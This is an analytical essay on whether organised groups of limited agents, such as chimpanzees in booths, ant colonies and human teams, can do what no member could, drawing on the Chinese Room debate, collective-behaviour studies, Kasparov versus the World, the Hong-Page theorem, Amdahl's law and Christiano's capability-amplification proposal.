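The chimpanzees' trainers have to get the program from somewhere. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, readers of Bostrom's book argued about how much this matters. One pointed out that a person can carry out by hand every step of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can perform any computation. If so, humans can already solve every problem a computer can, and it is unclear what advantage a superior mind would have apart from speed.

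Another reader replied that solving a real problem this way requires finding the right algorithm first. The reader imagined a Dark Lord handing you a fantastically fast universal computer, which you then give to a monkey. The monkey may know it wants unlimited bananas, but it has no idea how to use the computer to get them. The reader expected to do better than the monkey, but not well enough to make every change they wanted in the world.

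Others doubted that people are accurate enough to act as computers. One had emulated a Turing machine in a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle, comparing the work to double-entry bookkeeping. The reply was that a designer can allow for a steady error rate of, say, 5 per cent. Circuits of NAND gates can tolerate that rate if the gates' errors are independent.

Another comment distinguished an agent that could do any intellectual task *if* it followed the right procedure from an agent that can work out the right procedure for itself. I think this distinction is the central issue, and it explains why both sides sound right.

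 Following a procedure is enough to get the novel written, but somebody still has to find the procedure, and nobody thinks chimpanzees could.

People divide work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess-playing "paper machine" that Alan Turing wrote in the 1940s. It was a list of written instructions that a person could follow to produce legal moves without knowing that chess existed.

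The distinction also matters for the inference from chimpanzees to superintelligence. If people had a copy of a superintelligent program, a group of them could in principle be arranged to run it by hand and do whatever it could do, though perhaps millions of years too late to be useful. But they could not produce the program themselves if only a superintelligence could write it.

### Would anything in the machine understand the novel?

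A machine with chimpanzees for parts might produce a novel that none of the chimpanzees understands. Philosophers have argued about similar machines for decades, mainly to find out whether a computer could have a mind.

*The China Brain* (Block, 1978) argues against functionalism, the theory that something is a pain or a belief because of the job it does, whatever it consists of. Block imagined a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man follows a single rule, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card on the wall to M when the card shows G and light 17 is on. Together the rules match the way your mind responds, so the body behaves as you would. Block then replaced the little men with a billion Chinese citizens, who use two-way radios to run the body for an hour.

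Block doubted that such a system would feel anything. But he granted that it could simulate a person, despite the "low level of intelligence required of each little man", and that ability is what matters for writing a novel. He also saw no reason to count slowness against it, since we might one day meet intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through time-lapse photography. A writer that produces three word-pieces a year is a similar case.

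The number of workers is a more serious problem for Block. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports an objection by Churchland and Churchland that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men. The number gets this large when each worker waits for one combination of inputs, because a hundred million on-or-off inputs have about that many combinations. Gates avoid the problem because they compute each answer instead of looking it up. Adding two ten-digit binary numbers would take about a million workers by Block's method, one for each possible pair, but fewer than a hundred of the chimpanzees in booths.

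In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) went further than Block and denied that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a book of rules, written in English, for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in stories and questions, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

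According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block and the philosopher David Cole both replied that the result would be more like two people in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. Cole also imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would doubt that together they produced somebody who understood English, since none of them did, but they would be wrong.

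Dneprov's story contains the same dispute. The professor concludes that machines cannot think, because the people in the stadium had no idea what they were doing. A student objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts either. The professor replies that in that case the air must have been full of "machine superthoughts", and the student sits down. The student could have answered that the same joke can be made about a brain.

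Douglas Hofstadter was more sympathetic to the idea in his dialogue *Ant Fugue* (1979), in which an anteater converses with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary. The anteater draws trails in the moist ground with a stick, the ants follow them, and the new trails that form are the colony's reply. He eats ants but is on good terms with the colony, because he is talking to the colony and not to any of its members. Hofstadter makes it easy to imagine mindless parts forming a mind at a higher level, but he says little about how real ants could produce the colony's replies.

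Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought he had not shown that no program could. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Our sense that a stadium or a set of booths doesn't understand anything may be just as unreliable.

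None of this affects whether the text gets written. Block and Searle both assume that their systems behave exactly as a person would, and the working definition of a novel does not depend on what the writer understood. A stricter definition could require the writer to mean something by the story. The chimpanzee machine would then be a counterexample only if something like the systems reply is correct, and philosophers still disagree about that.

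### Who would be the author?

A reader who accepts the text as a novel may still deny that the chimpanzees wrote it. On this view, the ability lies in the program, and the chimpanzees are no more the authors than paper and ink are, because you could replace every chimpanzee with an electrical switch and get the same book, letter for letter. Cole makes a similar point about Searle's room. If somebody asks in Chinese how tall the writer is or what he had for breakfast, the answers don't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions don't affect them. The chimpanzees' friendships and appetites likewise wouldn't affect the story, except perhaps by causing errors.

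How much of the credit goes to the designer depends on the program. If it stores *Middlemarch* and prints it out, George Eliot is the author and the machine only copies her work. But the people who build a language model choose a training method and a vast collection of texts, and they can't predict what story will come out. It would be odd to say they wrote that story, just as it would be to credit a novelist's teachers with her books. Even so, whatever ability the machine has came from outside the chimpanzees.

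The usual reply is that neurons did not design the brain either. Evolution shaped it and other people taught it language, yet we still say that the novelist wrote the book. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a whole can have an ability only if its parts designed it. It does not make the chimpanzees authors, because nobody credits a novelist's neurons with her books. If anything in the booths deserves to be called the writer, it is the whole machine. But the machine is an organisation of chimpanzees, and the claim was that no such organisation would ever write a novel.

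The comparison with neurons also fails because neurons grow and connect without a supervisor, following inherited instructions that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. The chimpanzee machine would stop without its trainers. Evolution has not fitted chimpanzees to work as parts of a larger brain, so the success of neurons is very little evidence of what chimpanzees could set up for themselves.

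The arranged reading is therefore false in principle, if it allows any organisation and any amount of time. It is still a safe prediction in practice, because nobody will keep a million chimpanzees working levers for 41,000 years. Refuting it also reveals almost nothing about chimpanzees, because pigeons might work just as well and switches would work better. A defender could ban designs that bring in the ability to write from outside, but would then have to say how much help is too much, since every human writer has had a great deal. The refutation does not affect the unaided reading, under which the chimpanzees would have to invent the booths, the wiring and the program themselves.

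## What have ant colonies and human groups done that no member could?

No one designs or trains an ant colony, yet its workers divide up jobs and respond to each other's signals. They inherit this organisation rather than invent it. Colonies therefore show how much animals with very little individual ability can achieve together when no one has to run the organisation.

A group can finish a job faster than any one member could, get it right more often, cover more ground, or do something that no member could do in any amount of time. Only the last is a gain in kind, and the claim about chimpanzees is that organising them will never produce such a gain in novel-writing. It can be hard to distinguish a gain in kind from a large gain in reliability, because a member that fails repeatedly might still succeed eventually.

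### Ants and people in the same maze

Groups and individuals are hard to compare because they usually face different problems. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a puzzle they could build at any size. The solver has to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end through the slit, is wrong.

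The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, which pulled the load towards their nest because they mistook it for food. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), they worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in a group of 26, and pulled on handles that measured their force. Some of the human groups could talk. Others wore masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants do.

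Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* gives approximate success rates. Very few single ants solved the puzzle, while small groups of ants solved it about half the time and large groups always did, given enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts. Groups of people who could talk did so about 75 per cent of the time, and silent groups only about 17 per cent.

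Dreyer and colleagues used a simulation to explain the ants' success. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a small group, each newcomer jerks the load off course. In a large group, no single ant can redirect the load, so it slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. The direction of movement works as the group's short-term memory, because no ant has to remember where the load was going.

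A few single ants did solve the puzzle, so the group's results show a huge gain in reliability rather than a new ability. But the group's method is closer to a new ability, because a lone ant cannot keep to a course in this way. No ant in the group grasps the shape of the problem, so a group can sometimes do better than its best member's understanding allows. However, the rule happens to suit mazes, and 80 ants still do not reach the human level. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, told Nautilus, for *The Collective Power of Ants*, that a single person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants.

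The silent human groups did worse than single people because they chose the most obvious move. Each person seems to have backed the option that the others would probably choose, even when that person thought another was better. Talking removed this problem but helped little otherwise. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that the talking groups did about as well as their average member and not as well as their best, although it also found that they did slightly better than individuals. The groups may have been bad at recognising which member to follow. They also had no pen, paper or time to study the puzzle beforehand, which help human groups a great deal elsewhere. In a 1936 maze experiment by Gurnee, which AI Impacts summarises, groups finished faster and made fewer false moves than individuals.

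### How a colony chooses a nest

The ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* lives in rock crevices and has to find a new home when the old one fails. *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013) describes how a colony chooses one. A scout inspects a site and, if she likes it, leads one nestmate there. The nestmate inspects it too and, if she agrees, fetches another. Once enough ants support a site, the workers stop leading each other and carry the rest of the colony there.

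Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested this in 2012 by offering colonies and lone ants a choice of two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight, while lone ants did much worse with eight, according to Arizona State University's *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*. With eight nests, a lone ant picked a good one only half the time, no better than chance, as Zielinski reports in *Ants' hive mind*. An ant in a colony visited only one or two of the eight, so it never had to take in more than it could handle.

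The colony could take in more nests than a lone ant, which helped it choose reliably. Lone ants can choose well between two nests, so the colony was not doing a new kind of thing. More surprisingly, a colony can compare nests even though most of its members have seen only one. As an invented example, suppose that ten scouts find a good nest and ten find a poor one, and that an ant accepts the good nest 80 per cent of the time and the poor one 40 per cent. The good nest then starts with eight supporters and the poor one with four. If every supporter brings one new ant in each round, and the new ants accept at the same rates, the nests have about 47 and 11 supporters after three rounds. The good nest's lead has grown from two to one to more than four to one without any ant comparing the two. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a model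 with a similar accept-or-reject rule reproduces the choices that colonies actually make.

Colonies also resist decoys, which are poor options that make a similar but better option look more attractive. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that decoy nests had no effect on the choices of 26 colonies, whereas later work found that they do mislead single ants. An ant that has seen only one nest has nothing to compare it with, so a decoy can't distort her judgement.

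*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reports a further experiment, which measured how quickly lone ants and colonies chose a nest when offered a good one, a poor one or both. Lone ants took longer to decide with both available than with only one, because they went back and forth between the two. Colonies decided faster with both, because support for each nest grew separately and the colony moved as soon as either had enough, which tends to happen sooner with two nests than with one. Lone ants and colonies were about equally accurate when both nests were available, with lone ants ending up in the poor nest about 16 per cent of the time and colonies about 18 per cent.

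The same procedure can do worse than a single ant when the choice is easy. In 2013, Sasaki and colleagues varied the difference in brightness between two nests. *Temnothorax* ants prefer the dark, and when the nests were nearly alike, colonies chose the darker one more often than single ants did. But when one was dark and the other brightly lit, single ants were right 90 per cent of the time and colonies only 80 per cent, according to Yong. A group that protects its members from too much information can also keep them from learning a decisive fact. If many scouts happen to find the bright nest early, it can gain enough support to be chosen before any ant has promoted the dark one. A lone ant who visits both sees the difference at once.

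### Planning without a planner

These are all choices between existing things. Writing a story means preparing for things that have not happened yet, and ants do something that looks like preparation. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, 2025) describes how, while some longhorn crazy ants haul a large piece of food, others remove pebbles from the path ahead of it.

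The clearing makes sense only for large loads. A large load took a median of 182 seconds to get through a narrow corridor filled with beads, compared with 13 seconds when the corridor was empty. The beads made a difference of about one second for ants that carried crumbs on their own. The ants removed 259 beads in four trials with a large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs.

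No ant seems to know why it clears the beads. Fresh scent marks trigger the clearing, and ants that had never met the food cleared beads when they came across the marks, even when there was no food. Fonio and colleagues conclude that the goal exists only at the level of the group. Clearing makes the colony faster, and the group appears to look ahead although its members don't. But any ant can move a bead, and evolution could have produced the link between scent and clearing over a very long time, much as a designer writes a program. Nothing suggests that a colony could work out a similar response to an obstacle its ancestors never met.

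Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues looked for group reasoning in chimpanzees in a recent experiment, *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*. They used a tube shaped like an upside-down U. An experimenter drops food in at the top, and it may come out of either end, so a chimpanzee alone can be sure of catching it only by holding a hand under each. In earlier studies with a similar tube, most chimpanzees covered only one end, as three-year-old children often do. The researchers reasoned that two chimpanzees might solve the problem together if each expected the food at a different end and covered that one. The pair would then be prepared for both possibilities, even if neither animal could think of more than one.

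Warren and colleagues tested 21 chimpanzees alone, then in 38 pairs, then alone again. In 684 trials with pairs, the two animals covered one end each only 12 times. However, 11 of the 21 had already used both hands at least once when first tested alone, and one did so in all 18 trials. When a partner did not get in the way, chimpanzees used both hands more often than they had before being paired, and the improvement lasted when they were alone again. The researchers think that competition made the chimpanzees concentrate.

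So having a partner made individual chimpanzees more reliable, but it didn't lead the pair to reason together. The set-up gave them little reason to share, since whoever caught the food ate it, and a pair is the smallest possible group. The chimpanzees may also have been attracted to the ends of the tube without thinking about where the food might go. Still, each animal only had to hold out one hand to divide the task, and chimpanzees left to organise themselves almost never did this.

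### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

Psychologists have asked whether some groups are more intelligent than others in a way that their members' abilities don't explain. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common general intelligence. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. According to AI Impacts, the groups' tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources.

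In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three people worked on such tasks, and groups that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. A single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well a group later played draughts against a computer. The average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the cleverest member were poor predictors of this. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave a similar result. Groups scored higher on the common factor if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, no one person did most of the talking, and they included more women.

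Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to repeat this in 2017, in three studies with 312 people, and got a very different result. The members' intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and for all of them in a statistical model that removed measurement error. Taking turns and the number of women made no difference. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and doubted that the tasks shared a general factor.

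Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, answered in 2021 with a much larger analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' individual skill does. Their larger sample is a strong point in their favour, since 312 people can form at most 156 separate groups. But some of the team were defending their own earlier finding, and their measure of how well a group works together depends partly on the group's performance. Both collaboration and individual skill probably matter, with their relative weight depending on the tasks and on how much the people sampled differ in ability.

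Woolley's finding can't prove that good teamwork makes up for low ability, though people sometimes read it that way, because everyone in these studies was an adult human within a fairly narrow range of ability. Height may be a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, but a team of five-year-olds would still lose to them. The studies also compare groups with other groups and don't test whether a group did something its members could not. If Bates and Gupta are right that individual ability limits groups even within the human range, that would support the chimpanzee claim. The claim would be no weaker if Woolley and Riedl are right, since nobody has shown that good teamwork closes a gap like the one between species.

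Other experiments do show gains from teamwork or numbers. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better, which is a gain in reliability. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups with a history of working together detected lies better than newly formed groups, which earlier research had found to be no better at this than individuals.

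### Kasparov versus the World

People on both sides of the debate cite a 1999 chess game as evidence of how a group does against a much more capable opponent. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against anyone who cared to take part. *Kasparov versus the World* (Nielsen, 2007) describes the game, which Microsoft ran on the internet with one move every 24 hours. The World played whichever move got the most votes. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted at some point, with more than 5,000 voting on a typical move. Voters ranged from grandmasters to people who barely knew the rules. On one turn, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, and moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got up to 10 per cent.

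Microsoft had appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves and provided a forum for discussion. Most of the experts ignored the forum, but one of the four advisers, Irina Krush, did not. She was fifteen and the United States women's champion. She read through the arguments and insults, corresponded with stronger players, and built a public tree of analysis showing each promising move, the possible replies, and the best reasons for and against. The tree kept people from wasting time on lines somebody had already refuted.

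On the tenth move, Krush suggested an idea that nobody had played before, which Kasparov later called great. From then until move 50, the World always played what she recommended, even when the other three advisers disagreed. Stronger players began sending her ideas, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won the international federation's version of the world title that summer. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning.

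The game turned in Kasparov's favour after move 51. Coordination also broke down near the end, when Krush's recommendation for move 58 did not reach the voters in time and they chose a losing move. The World resigned after 62 moves. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other in his career.

This performance seems to have depended more on how the World team was organised than on having many people vote. In an earlier game, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a World team that also chose its moves by vote but had no comparable way of pooling its analysis. Two games against different opponents are only weak evidence, however. Condorcet's theorem does not explain the performance, because most people seem to have followed Krush's recommendations instead of judging each position independently.

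The group's main advantages were that many people could examine more lines than one analyst could, and that they found each other's mistakes. Nielsen goes further and takes the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's ability. The group plausibly did play well beyond Krush's ability, since Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten her easily. But nobody tested how well Khalifman could have played alone with a day for each move. Kasparov argued that he had really been playing Krush's management team, though Krush insisted that her recommendations drew on many other people's ideas.

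The World's defeat is better known as evidence that many weaker minds can't match one stronger mind, as in Arbital's argument about companies. It is much weaker evidence for that because Kasparov read the public forum where the World did most of its thinking. He could see which replies his opponents feared, which plans they had dropped and where their analysis was wrong, and he could build on their best ideas.

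The result still has value, because Kasparov had to find moves that thousands of people had missed or misjudged. But if he had seen only the World's moves, the World might have drawn or even won. Its performance is more impressive because it came close to drawing with the champion while explaining its intentions to him. The game is therefore not clear evidence of a limit on what a group of good players can do. It is even weaker evidence about groups of weak players, because the World's side included several of the strongest players alive.

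### The Hong and Page theorem

Krush combined suggestions from people who saw different things, and the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 about why that can work. In their model, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions. Each solution *x* has a value *V*(*x*), and one solution, *x*\*, is better than all the others. A solver starts from some solution and keeps improving on it until stuck. φ(*x*) is the solution where a particular solver gets stuck after starting at *x*. Solvers in a group take turns, each carrying on from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

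Their theorem assumes that:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) is at least *V*(*x*).
- For every solution other than *x*\*, there is some solver who can improve on it.
- One type of solver does better on average than every other type.

Hong and Page then draw a large pool of solvers at random. They show that, for suitable pool and group sizes, a randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

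Suppose five drafts of an ending are worth from 1 to 5 points. Anna can turn any of the three worst into the draft worth 4, but can't improve that one. Ben can't improve the three worst, but he can turn the draft worth 4 into the one worth 5. If each starts equally often from every draft, Anna finishes with 4.2 points on average and Ben with 3.2, so Anna is the better writer. Ten people exactly like Anna also average 4.2, because they all get stuck at the draft worth 4, while Anna and Ben together always reach 5.

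In the theorem, the best individuals in a large enough pool are all copies of one type, so a team of them is no better than one member. A large enough random group includes every type, so by the second assumption it can't get stuck before reaching *x*\*.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the solutions were 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searched for a higher value by trying three jumps in turn, each between 1 and 12 points ahead. The ten best solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, and ten chosen at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck at many of the same points.

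In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, and showed that it needed an extra assumption. She argued that the repaired theorem is trivial, because a group that is assumed to always reach the best answer will beat a group of clones that can't. She thought the simulation's result came from randomness rather than diversity, and that neither the theorem nor the simulation justified conclusions about how universities or companies should choose people.

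Defenders reply that the result, though simple, is useful because it identifies the condition that matters. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that choosing solvers at random helps only because it tends to produce a varied group. But a study he published that year with Patrick Grim and others ran the simulation on less random problems, where the value of one solution helps predict the value of its neighbours. On those problems, a group of the best individuals often did better than a randomly chosen one, because what made them good in one part of the problem also worked in others. Most real skills, including writing, probably carry over in a similar way.

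Thompson's criticism is fair when applied to the general slogan that diversity beats ability. But the claim about chimpanzees depends most on the second assumption, which the theorem does not prove. A group gets stuck only at solutions that none of its members can improve. A new member helps only if they can improve at least one of these solutions, so adding a billion members who get stuck in the same places would not help. If everyone in the example were like Anna, the group would never get past the draft worth 4. This would not contradict the theorem, because its second assumption would not hold.

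Members can sometimes avoid a shared sticking point by trying different approaches. Real animals also vary from day to day, so one that seems stuck may only be very unlikely to make progress. But the first assumption would also be a problem for chimpanzees, because it requires solvers who can tell a better story from a worse one.

Researchers can test whether a group's members get stuck in the same place. All 66 chimpanzees at the peanut machine in Zambia were stuck at the same point until humans trained a demonstrator for each group.

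## Which tasks cannot be shared out among weaker workers?

A group gains from having many members only if the task lets them combine their abilities. In the 1960s the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how members' contributions combine. The examples in the table below come from Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, and the last column follows the University of Oregon's *Task performance*.

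| Kind of task | How contributions combine | Example | How well the group should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | The group's result is the sum of what its members do | Clerks who each process credit card applications | Better than its best member |
| Compensatory | The group averages its members' judgements | Stockbrokers who average their forecasts of a share price | Better than most of its members |
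| Disjunctive | The group picks one member's answer | A team that enters the best of its members' designs in a competition | As well as its best member, if it can recognise the best answer |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | A team of mountain climbers | As well as its worst member |

Writing a novel can involve all four kinds of task. Typing up pages is additive, and choosing the best of several openings is disjunctive. But the finished book is partly conjunctive, because one chapter that contradicts the rest can spoil the whole book.

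Steiner's classification also includes complementary tasks, in which members do different parts of a job, as in an orchestra or a company. Most organised work is of this kind, but some tasks cannot be divided into parts. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of moving a piano, which people have to do together at the same time. Weak workers can still do this because their strength adds up, so six people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. It is much less clear that understanding adds up in the same way.

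According to *The Task Space*, a recent framework for research on teams, it remains unclear when groups beat people working separately, and the answer depends heavily on the task. A task with obvious parts may still be hard to divide for at least three reasons: some parts have to wait for others, the workers have to keep each other informed, and a single part may be more than any worker can take in.

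### Work that has to happen in order

The limit that order imposes has a simple formula. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the single fast computer against people who thought that significant advances could come only from connecting many computers. Suppose that *N* workers can share a proportion *P* of a job, and that the rest has to happen one step at a time. According to what is now called Amdahl's law, the group is faster than a single worker by a factor of

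1 / ((1 − *P*) + *P*/*N*).

As *N* grows, *P*/*N* shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − *P*). If the workers can do 95 per cent of the job in parallel, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20 times the speed of one worker. Ten workers are about 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred about 16.8 times and a thousand about 19.6 times. Saylor Academy describes the same case as a program that takes 20 hours, one of which the processors cannot share, so the program takes at least an hour however many processors there are.

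Amdahl's own estimate was lower. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he thought that about 40 per cent of the instructions in real programs had to run in sequence. He thought programmers might halve that share but were unlikely ever to cut it to a third of its size, so he put the maximum speedup at between five and seven times.

A common reply is that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of doing the old ones faster, and that the part of the work they can share often grows more than the part they can't. This helps if the goal is a thousand novels, which a thousand novelists can write side by side, but not if the goal is one novel whose last chapter depends on all the earlier ones.

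Amdahl's law, however, limits only how fast a group can work. It assumes that a single worker could do the whole job, given enough time. A group of weak workers that had to write every sentence of a novel in order could take turns and still finish it, though slowly. Having to work in order limits what the group can do only if something goes wrong when one worker hands over to the next.

### The cost of keeping each other informed

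A group of *n* people who must all talk to one another has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to maintain, which is 6 links for four people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, made this point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and warned that adding people to a late project makes it later.

Suppose everybody works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it talking to each colleague. A team of *n* people then has *n*(40 − (*n* − 1)/2) hours a week left for the job. This total peaks at 820 hours with 40 or 41 people, about what 20 or 21 people could do if they never had to talk. With 81 people, no time is left for the job.

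Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each manager has ten subordinates, a four-level hierarchy of 1,111 people needs only 1,110 links, compared with more than 600,000 if they all talked to each other. But a message between two people at the bottom may pass through five others. If each of the five preserves 90 per cent of what matters, only 59 per cent arrives. A hierarchy therefore works best for tasks in which the people at the bottom rarely need to know what the others are doing.

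### Ideas too wide for one worker

A step may also be too wide, meaning that it requires considering more related ideas at once than any of the workers can. Suppose a worker can compare only two statements at a time and has to check a story in which Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. Any two of these statements are compatible, so the worker finds nothing wrong. Only someone who considers all three together can see the contradiction. With a ring of thirty such statements, even a worker who could consider 29 at once would miss it.

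Written notes solve this particular problem. One worker reads the first two statements and writes down that Anna is older than Carl, and another compares that note with the third statement. For the ring of 30, 28 notes and one final comparison are enough. The workers take longer, but none needs a better memory.

This works because the notes are short and somebody knew what to write in them. A designer can break any computation into small steps, as with the chimpanzees in booths, so in principle workers who can consider only a little at once can always make up for it by using notes and taking more time. But finding the right steps may itself require someone who can consider the whole problem. Workers who write notes also have to guess what later workers will need. A worker who summarises chapter 2 of a novel may leave out the colour of a coat that turns out to matter in chapter 30.

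A group can sometimes solve a problem that none of its members understands. Ludwig discusses Theiner, Allen and Goldstone's example of people walking across lawns between university buildings. Each wants a short route but also prefers ground that others have already flattened. Under the right conditions, the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and none of the walkers is trying to solve it. The worn grass records earlier walks, as notes would, and each walker improves the network just by choosing an easy route. Nobody has found a similar rule for prose that would let writers produce a good plot by each improving the sentence in front of them.

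### Christiano and Yudkowsky on short-lived workers

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made the most ambitious case for dividing up thought. In 2016 he proposed "capability amplification", which means using many copies of a weak problem-solver to do what one copy can't. His example was an assistant that doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person could ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar dissolves better. Developers would then train a new assistant to imitate the person and the old assistant working together, and repeat the process with the new one. If every round brings an improvement, the final system could be far more capable than the person who started it.

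Christiano hoped to build safe AI this way, starting from systems that imitate people working for a short time, such as a day. It is easier to collect many examples of a day's work than of a year's. One case he found hard was whether people who live for one day and have never learned calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them would ever understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who together still wrote correct sentences about it.

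Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, objected with a similar example, in which each worker also lasts one day. The workers start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. They might do it by carrying out the steps of an AI program they didn't understand, but then each would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". His main concern was safety, since well-meaning workers can't keep a system's behaviour good if they have no idea what it is doing. He also wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

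Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties. He thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can break up mental work, and that experiments on simple tasks could settle the disagreement.

Yudkowsky's example combines two limits, an IQ of 90 and a lifespan of one day. Most of its force comes from the lifespan, because a person with an IQ of 90 who lives for seventy years can learn a trade and bring up children, and could probably write a novel of some kind. Chimpanzees, by contrast, live for decades but lack the abilities needed to write one.

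Commenters on Yudkowsky's post tried to find the point where dividing up a task fails. One, who was sceptical of amplification, was asked to compare 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, with one scientist working for a year. The sceptic thought the 100,000 would probably do at least as well, but expected a trillion scientists with ten minutes each to fail unless they became "human transistors". A week is long enough to learn what earlier workers discovered and add to it, but ten minutes may not be.

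A defender of amplification replied that workers can share out knowledge as well as labour. If a theory consists of two conditions that reality has to meet, one worker can handle the first and another the second. The defender claimed this works for anything people can state formally, including calculus, because workers can follow the formal rules slowly where an expert would see the answer at once. This is a good reply for mathematics, but it is weaker for skills that people can't put into rules. An ear for good prose may be among the human abilities that, as the defender conceded, might lie in the training of a whole brain, so that nobody can use them piece by piece.

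### Ten minutes each

Ought (2018), a research organisation, set out to test whether people can answer hard questions by dividing the work among individuals who don't know the overall problem, an idea it called factored cognition. In one of its experiments, a relay, each person had a strict time limit but didn't have to divide the task in any particular way.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 programmers worked in relay on problems from the website Project Euler between September and November 2018. These problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, add something, and leave the problem to a player new to it. The researchers estimated that one player working alone would need 20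 to 90 minutes per problem.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. But they spread this time unevenly, and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. The longest relay had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Finding the mistake meant understanding both the problem and the program, which took more than ten minutes.

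One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that could be done without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

A relay needs many more players as handovers take longer. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of useful work, and each player spends *h* of their ten minutes reading old notes and writing new ones. The relay then needs 60/(10 − *h*) players, which is 10 if *h* is four minutes and 60 if it is nine. If *h* reaches ten minutes, no number of players can finish. Since notes tend to get longer as the work goes on, a relay can start well and then permanently stop making progress.

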